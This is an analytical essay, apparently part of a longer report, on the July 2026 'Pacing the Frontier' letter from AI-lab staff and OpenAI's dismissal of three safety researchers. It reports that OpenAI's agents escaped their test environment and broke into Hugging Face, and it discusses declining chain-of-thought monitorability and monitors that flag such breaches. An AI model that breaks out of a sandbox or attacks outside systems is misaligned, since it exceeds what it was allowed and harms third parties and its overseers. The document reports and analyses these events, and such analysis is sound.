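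A better test would be feasible. Researchers could recruit employees willing to discuss AI risk, offer a conversation to a random half, and ask everyone six months later what they had done at work. If 15% of those offered a conversation took some new action, compared with 5% of the others, the study would need about 280 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More OpenAI employees than that signed the July 2026 letter, although persuading employees to answer questions about their work would be harder than getting their signatures.

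## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies, came out on 28 July 2026 and had more than 1,100 signatures by the end of that day. The signers addressed the US government instead of their managers, and two of their employers endorsed the letter. It is strong evidence that many people who build frontier AI worry about the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence that staff can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

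### What the signers requested

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of building their successors, and their capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Its signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately.

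They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the means of doing so to exist in case it became necessary.

The signers didn't list the tools they had in mind. In comments reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, said they probably wanted work on a treaty that both the United States and China would have reason to sign, talks between the two countries, and technology to check that neither was cheating. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, for instance, each country would need some way to detect a larger run in the other.

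Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the policy researcher Tim Fist also pointed out that the letter doesn't specify what form any intervention would take. Leaving this open made the letter easier to sign. But the letter sets no deadline and lists no tools, so it is hard to judge whether the government has done what the signers wanted, and officials could present almost any meeting with China as a response.

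### How the organisers collected signatures

Astral Codex Ten credits the letter mostly to two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Neither appears to have publicly described how it approached employees, but the signatures provide some evidence.

The letter had 1,134 signatures late on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The total rose to 1,224 the next day, according to Mowshowitz, and to 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). It reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). About 86% of those who had signed by 2 August did so by the end of the first day.

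The organisers had almost certainly recruited most of these people in private. "We Will Not Be Divided", by contrast, gained most of its signatures after journalists began reporting on it. Collecting names privately protects the early signers, because their names first appear in public on a list of a thousand rather than twenty.

The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior signatories, as Mowshowitz observed. The published list begins with chief scientists and company founders. The organisers paid attention to how the list looked. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon signed with a real name, but said the organisers had decided the pseudonym was "cooler".

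Outsiders then directly addressed employees who had not signed. Mowshowitz ended a long post about the letter by asking them to consider signing.

Sam Altman told reporters the day after the letter was published that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman had already discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, with coining the term "pacing".

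A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the disclosure seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. The alarm probably made people more willing to sign. It is less likely to have prompted the letter, since a week is very little time to agree on a text with one company and collect signatures at several others.

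### What share of staff signed

The AI researcher Andrew Trask counted the names on the website on the evening of 28 July and divided them by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
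| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

As with "We Will Not Be Divided", these percentages understate support among researchers, since many staff do other work. If 1,500 of the people at Anthropic did research and 400 of its 546 signers were among them, 27% of its researchers would have signed, nearly three times the figure in the table. The 1,500 and the 400 are invented, and nobody can get the real numbers from the list, because many signers gave no job title and others gave "Member of Technical Staff", which covers many kinds of work. Some signers clearly weren't researchers, such as the recruiter and the public-sector account executive at Anthropic who appear in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day.

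LinkedIn totals can also be too high, because some people forget to update their profiles and some contractors list the company they work for. OpenAI's total is more than twice the workforce of about 4,500 reported that summer. With the reported figure, OpenAI's share would be 7.8% instead of 3.3%, not far behind Anthropic's.

By contrast, Google's figure of 1.9% is probably too high for DeepMind alone, at least before any adjustment for people who don't do research. The headcount of 10,219 seems to cover only DeepMind, since Alphabet employs nearly 200,000 people, but the 199 signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business.

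Trask left out Meta, which had 62 signers on the first day. Mowshowitz thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only company conspicuously absent.

### "Pacing" instead of "pause"

Earlier campaigners had asked for a pause, a word that suggests stopping now. "Pacing" can mean anything from a slight slowdown to a long halt, so people who disagree about how much slowing is needed can all support it. The letter also does not mention human extinction, although some signers fear it.

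Mowshowitz argues that this breadth was the letter's main achievement. People could sign even if they thought the time to slow down had not come, or might never come, and without accepting any particular view of the danger. He also approves of the phrase about building on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which presented the request to the White House as an extension of its own policy. That policy was fairly erratic, and Nolan reports that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules and had forced Anthropic to suspend two of them for several weeks.

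Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, welcomed the letter but accused it of "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

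Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". A reader might take it to mean preventing another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. Soares thought references to security measures and oversight made the problem sound more manageable than it is, because neither would hold back an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Soares suggested writing instead that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

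Mowshowitz preferred that sentence and agreed that the letter's opening was too weak, but thought many of the signers would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop". This seems right, since Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping", and Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

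The disagreement is therefore about whether officials respond more to who signs a warning or to how frightening it is. For a letter from employees, who signs probably matters more. Soares and others at MIRI have published blunter warnings for years, and another one would have added little. The letter showed the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta agreeing in public that the world might need to slow AI down, which outsiders could not have supplied.

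The organisers also partly got round the problem by publishing signers' personal comments beside the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, raised the possibility of an indefinite ban on AI development. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a comment, and busy officials are unlikely to read the comments.

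Some press coverage dropped the letter's careful wording. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. The letter thus drew some of the attention, and presumably some of the opposition, that a stronger demand would have drawn. This strengthens Soares's case a little, because if much of the public was going to hear "slow down" anyway, the soft wording mainly helped to win over signers and their employers.

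### Whether it was staff pressure

Anthropic's managers had already made a request similar to the letter's, whereas staff letters usually ask managers for something they would rather not do. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It then endorsed the letter, citing its own research on AI that builds its successors.

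Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter after it was published, on the same day. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought that either Amodei had waited to avoid putting pressure on employees, or the organisers had not involved him until the letter was public. Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the project and had let nonprofits present it as their own. That would have made it look more spontaneous and less like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which can break antitrust law. Alexander gave this theory a 30% chance.

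That number is only a guess. Altman's remark shows that at least one company contributed to the text by commenting on a draft, but that is much less involvement than running the campaign.

At Anthropic, any pressure may have come from managers, since employees could have felt expected to sign a letter that their chief executive supported. That pressure can't have been very strong, because about nine in ten of the people who listed Anthropic as their employer had not signed by the first evening.

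Sam Altman did not sign the letter, but OpenAI endorsed it. Alexander suspected the company was trying to please both its safety-minded employees and the Trump administration. If he is right, staff did influence OpenAI, but the public statement they obtained committed the company to very little.

The letter looks most like staff pressure at Google and Meta, where employees took a public position that their employers had not. When Alexander wrote about the letter, neither Demis Hassabis nor Mark Zuckerberg had signed it, and neither company's official account had endorsed it. Neither company is known to have changed its position because of the letter.

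The signers could have tested their employers by asking for something from them as well. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, commented that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. If the letter had included that request, the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic would have committed the two companies to work that outsiders could ask about later.

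The letter's clearest effect on staff may have been to show them where their colleagues stood. Alexander thought employees could now see that senior executives approved of supporting a slowdown, which makes the subject safer to raise at work. Jacob Coxon, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch signed the letter in July and went further that autumn by resigning publicly. They probably had strong views already, so signing may not have influenced their decisions to leave.

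### The government's response

The White House does not appear to have answered the letter directly. What it did over the following two months points in different directions.

The step closest to the letter's request was a set of talks between the US and China. These were being planned before the letter existed, so it can't have prompted them, though it could have affected what the American side wanted to discuss. *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning to discuss the risks of frontier models. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build the trust that a later agreement would need, but it does not slow AI development. No known account of the talks or the hotline credits the letter.

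On 5 August, eight days after the letter, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. The headline ties this work to AI models escaping control. The Hugging Face incident is a much more obvious cause than the letter's request for international tools, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn more.

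Donald Trump was unenthusiastic. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) reported in late September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. Scott Bessent had also ruled out a pause that month.

The administration was also hearing different advice from the industry. Willison describes a letter dated 24 July that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies eventually signed it, including OpenAI, which signed later, but not Anthropic. A company can support open models and still want the option to slow down, but pacing frontier development is harder once strong models are freely available. An official who preferred to do nothing could therefore point to OpenAI's signature on the open-weight letter.

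On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These are domestic measures, but the letter's signers had asked for an international effort. Auditors with good access could still be useful later, because any agreement to slow down would need someone to check what companies were doing.

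No source seems to link the Accord to the letter. An essay Amodei published 17 days before the Accord is a more plausible influence, because it made a similar and specific proposal that every company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised such access at OpenAI on the day the essay appeared. Amodei later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but did not claim to have caused it.

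A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post had predicted that the letter would fail, arguing that open letters work when they put pressure on management, as the one from OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and that the US government would not hand decisions about a military technology to an international body. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know how little they understand about AI and that credible public warnings give them political cover to act. So far the first reader has been closer to right about policy, but such cover could still matter if a later Congress or administration wants to use it.

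### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The signers had asked for the option to slow down, while Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed using outside evaluators, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and having the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

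The title of Amodei's essay clearly echoes the letter's, and Amodei had signed the letter. The claim that the letter influenced the essay therefore passes what process tracing calls a hoop test, meaning that it remains plausible, but there is no "smoking gun" evidence to confirm it. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind, which were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same two worries lay behind the letter, so the two documents could closely resemble each other without either having influenced the other. Anthropic had also been calling for a way to pause since June. The essay would probably have appeared without the letter, perhaps under another title.

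The second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

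Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presents this essay as a sequel to the September one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects it more loosely to the employees' letter, opening with the question of what it means to pace the frontier and a link to the earlier post about the letter. This places the letter and the training delay in the same continuing debate, but it isn't evidence that the letter led to the delay, and no source appears to say that it did.

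Employees may have influenced the decision without a letter, through their choice of where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A chief executive who believes this has a reason to be visibly cautious even if no one at the company complains. Amodei is praising his own strategy and gives no examples that outsiders could check, but the mechanism fits the known scarcity of these researchers.

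The delay itself probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. Using its forecasting model, the group estimates that the six-week delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic continued its other research, so its next AI model can start later but with better methods. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

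Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers and prestige by falling six weeks behind, but the delay could hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Lifland was more impressed by an experiment in the same announcement, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends as a legal requirement would postpone it by about two months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, including a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as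 "both infeasible and undesirable".

Even if the letter did contribute to the training delay, these estimates limit how much anyone could claim for it. If it deserved 10% of the credit, an invented and probably generous figure, its share of the delay would be between five and seven hours. The extra security work may be worth more than the time, since Anthropic could never regain control of a stolen model, but Anthropic has not published enough about that work for outsiders to judge.

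## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, the researcher credited with coining the term "pacing", about nine weeks after the July letter that popularised it. The company dismissed two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at around the same time. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. They say they were doing their jobs, which for Korbak and Balesni included talking to outside safety organisations. Who is right matters to advocates because most attempts to inform or support AI company staff depend on those staff feeling free to talk to outsiders.

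### When it happened

The best-supported date for the dismissals is Thursday 1 October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the story that day. The researchers' open letter of 8 October and OpenAI's statement of 9 October both put the dismissals "last week", which fits any day from Monday 28 September. In an opinion article, Koch and two co-authors place them two days after the White House Accord of 29 September, which gives 1 October, but they may have taken the date from the Journal's report. The dismissals could therefore have happened a day or two earlier without contradicting the researchers or OpenAI.

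### A safety problem that was also a trade secret

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper with researchers from across the industry on "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning as text before they act, and people or other software can read that text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. This stops working if a company changes a model's design so that its reasoning is no longer readable. Korbak and colleagues write that monitorability is getting worse, and Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop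 in the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra models.

On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the concerns it had raised. OpenAI had a commercial reason to protect the technique, but safety researchers elsewhere had reason to ask whether it made the model harder to monitor. They could hardly judge that without knowing something about how it worked, and even careful staff could disagree about how much it was acceptable to tell them.

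### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking the trust its work required. After they published their letter, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also denied retaliation, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

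OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe any of them or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

An employer can have good reasons to withhold such details, which might reveal the information it wants to protect or give a former employee grounds to sue. But without the details, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word in a dispute about its own conduct.

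### The researchers' account

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three add that OpenAI had never handled an investigation like this one and was still working out its internal policies. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

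Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Koch and his co-authors quote him as saying OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

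In her account of her dismissal, Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She does not mention contact with outsiders as a reason. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

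The researchers also deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say damaged their work on agreements between companies. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them. They also say they did not tell the press about their dismissal.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, and the policies were clear | No, and some policies were still being developed |
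| What did they do wrong? | A pattern of violations, with no details | Nothing, apart from one email opened by accident |
| Did confidential information leave the company? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared any with outsiders |
| Was their safety work the reason? | No | Balesni says it was, and Korbak says his contact with METR was the stated reason |

OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni all say that the company cited a loss of trust, but they disagree about the reasons for it, and neither side has published enough to settle the disagreement. Their accounts of what information left the company contradict each other less than they first appear to. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling "sensitive" information, while they deny sharing "confidential" information with anyone outside. Someone could break a rule about internal email or messaging apps without telling an outsider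 anything secret. Balesni also had to decide for himself which details were too sensitive to share, and OpenAI may have judged differently.

The researchers' account is more specific and so easier to check. OpenAI could disprove much of what Wang says by producing the IT department's records. But a specific account can still leave things out, and this one comes from three people defending their reputations.

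### The Signal chats

More details emerged later in October. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs.

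Using disappearing messages on Signal is weak evidence of a leak, because many people who work on security or AI safety do so routinely. Suppose that 90% of employees who leak secrets over Signal use disappearing messages, and so do 60% of those who chat innocently with outside experts. If a company thought there was a 10% chance that an employee had leaked, discovering that the employee used disappearing messages should raise its estimate to only about 14%. These figures are invented, but the estimate would rise much further only if innocent users rarely turned the setting on.

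A better argument for OpenAI concerns record keeping. Companies often have to keep business records, especially when they are being sued, and an employee who discusses work in disappearing messages may break a rule on keeping records whatever the messages say. If OpenAI had such a rule and had explained it to staff, using disappearing messages could have been a violation in itself. Deletion also hurts the researchers' defense, since they can't show that the missing messages were harmless by producing them.

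Free Press Journal also reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If the company was already looking for spies, it may have judged ambiguous conduct more harshly than a few months earlier. That would fit the researchers' complaint that "conduct that was considered normal last month" could now get someone dismissed.

### Why it matters to advocates

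Many news reports and politicians called the three researchers whistleblowers. Common Dreams did so on the first day, in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). The label fits them poorly, because by their own account they were not reporting wrongdoing. Korbak and Balesni say they were working with outside experts as part of their jobs.

That makes the case more worrying for advocates, because few employees blow the whistle but many talk to outside researchers, and much employee-directed advocacy depends on such conversations. Nonprofits use them to learn what worries staff, and staff learn whether experts elsewhere share their worries. METR was working at OpenAI's request, so if an employee can lose their job over contact with METR, contact with a campaigner the company didn't invite looks even riskier.

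California's whistleblower protections, including those in SB 53, cover reports to managers and certain authorities, so they probably would not cover a Signal chat with a researcher at a nonprofit.

Nonprofit support services commonly tell staff to keep sensitive conversations off company equipment. This helps much less if the company can later ask to check personal phones, because an employee who agrees may expose every outside contact, and one who refuses may look guilty. The checks also put colleagues' privacy at risk, since one phone can contain messages from dozens of people.

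Koch, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for sharing it. All three have campaigned on these issues. Their argument is slightly oversimplified, because a company can give evaluators access under a contract and still forbid individual employees from deciding for themselves what else to share. But that objection holds only if employees know what they may share, and the dismissed researchers say they did not.

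### Signs of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. They warned that the dismissals, and what people were saying about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

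These predictions are informed, since the three had just left and presumably still had friends at the company. But people contesting their dismissal would also be likely to make them.

A small increase in the perceived risk of dismissal could make employees much less willing to seek a second opinion from outside experts, even if OpenAI's rules have not changed. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and used to think that a frank conversation with an outside expert carried a 0.1% chance of dismissal. The expected loss was $2,000. If the researcher now puts the chance at 2%, the expected loss is $40,000.

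Departures from OpenAI's safety teams before the October dismissals can't be counted as evidence of the dismissals' effect, though the people who left may have had similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in mid-August that the heads of ethics and of safety systems and the chief futurist had left, and that a former leader of AI safety teams had gone in July. A messy reorganisation of the alignment teams was also under way.

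There is some evidence that staff were still willing to criticise OpenAI after the dismissals. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) relays an Axios report from late November, eight weeks after the dismissals, that staff at both companies feared new internal models were too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. However, a chilling effect might not reduce leaks to journalists at all. Employees who no longer dare to talk openly to METR may decide that an anonymous conversation with a reporter is safer. OpenAI would then lose the more careful kind of contact while still facing leaks to the press, which it likes least.

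Named signatures would be a better test. If far fewer OpenAI employees put their names to a letter like July's next year, while the numbers at Anthropic and Google held steady, fear would be a likely explanation.

The dismissals could also have provoked more protest. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", and the researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that staff had posted during the revolt of November 2023. The chief executive supported that revolt, but this appeal opposed a decision by his company.

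### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two days before news of the dismissals broke, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored warnings from its staff (reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two employees emailed top executives to say that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing.

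The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The exchange is well documented because the Times saw the emails, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures comes only from the two employees. The Times did not name them, and there is no good reason to assume that they were among the three researchers.

杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its research.

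His point about channels misses the problem. A hotline helps when a concern might otherwise never reach anyone with authority, but these emails had already reached top leadership. Advocates who focus on better hotlines should therefore expect only limited results. A formal report under OpenAI's written policy might have reached the board's safety committee, but the policy would not have delayed the tests in the meantime.

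The warnings may have looked less convincing to the executives at the time than they do in hindsight. Managers at a company like OpenAI probably hear many worries about testing. If they received 50 such warnings a year and only one came before a serious incident, pausing tests for three days each time would halt testing for 150 days. Having an engineer spend one day checking each warning would take 50 working days spread over the year and delay hardly anything. The more serious criticism is that the executives' reply, as reported, addressed only the schedule and not whether the employees were right.

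Later evidence suggests that the employees were right. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes an OpenAI report acknowledging that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. On 29 October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. That would have left plenty of time to stop it. The replay somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, because their builders knew what kind of attack to look for. The monitors would also be much less useful if they raised hundreds of false alarms. Still, OpenAI was able to build, within months, roughly the protection that the employees had said was missing.

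Because the emails put the warnings in writing, the Times could check them and lawmakers could ask about them, an effect the senders could not have planned. Warnings given only in a meeting would have been much easier to deny.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals and the ignored warnings. They posed 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

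Specific answers to these questions would settle most of what is in dispute. The answer to the last one would also show whether the dismissals were part of a pattern, which matters more to current staff than who was right in the three cases.

The lawmakers also asked Altman to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The promise would be hard to apply to this case, since OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. A commitment about which outsiders staff may talk to, and about what, would help them more.

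Members of Congress can't force a company to reply to a letter like this, and they may get little even when it does, as an earlier exchange shows. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures at both companies. Both sent some information, but neither was as open as the lawmakers had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI's reply, dated 31 August, did not mention the two employees' warnings, though the people who drafted it may not have known about the emails. The lawmakers learned of the emails from a newspaper four weeks later.

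### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The researchers' first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. The researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give auditors less access.

That did not happen. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

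The researchers' letter probably deserves little credit for the agreements. Altman had already promised evaluators such access in September, and OpenAI had signed the White House Accord, which included a commitment to outside auditors. If the letter and the criticism around it raised the chance of OpenAI reaching such agreements by the end of the year from 85% to 90%, they would account for about 6% of the result. The letter and criticism may have mattered more to the choice of METR, because dropping the evaluator at the centre of the dispute would have looked terrible.

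METR's inclusion also makes it unlikely that OpenAI objected to METR itself. More plausibly, the company wants contact with outsiders to go through contracts it negotiates rather than through relationships that individual researchers manage. Formal access has advantages, since an assessor with an agreement can request records and doesn't depend on one friendly employee. But it covers only the groups OpenAI selects, which don't include Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked at the time of the Signal chats.

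Assessors also need staff to talk to them, because they can seldom learn from documents which test the team rushed or which result nobody could explain. An employee who remembers what happened to Korbak may answer only the question asked. The researchers' request for clear rules on working with outside organisations may therefore matter more than it seems. Granting it would require almost nothing of OpenAI, and the new assessors would learn more.

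### Jacob Coxon's testimony

CBS News published its report on the dismissals with a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) announced that Coxon would testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, four days before the CBS report, alongside representatives of major AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to speak while the council considered a package of bills on AI safeguards. CBS described the witness as doubling down on the earlier warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control.

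Coxon is also an atypical whistleblower, because the resignation letter warned about where the whole industry was heading more than it reported particular misconduct at Anthropic. That probably made it safer to publish, since a general warning reveals no model designs and gives a former employer little to investigate.

The letter also reached far more people than most internal complaints could, with more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The article also credits the letter with uniting three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules in response, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to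 act "with urgency". It is hard to think of another AI researcher's resignation that drew so much political attention so quickly, though three senators are far short of a majority and the Hugging Face breach had already alarmed Congress that summer.

Coxon could speak this freely partly because he had given up his job and his unvested shares. Korbak and Balesni had tried to reduce the risks while still employed by sharing technical work with people who could check it. Their approach attracted almost no public attention until OpenAI dismissed them, but it gave outside experts regular contact with people who knew how the newest models behaved, which a resignation letter can't do. That knowledge goes out of date quickly once someone resigns. By December 2026, Coxon had been away from Anthropic's internal models for about three months, and the company had kept developing new ones.
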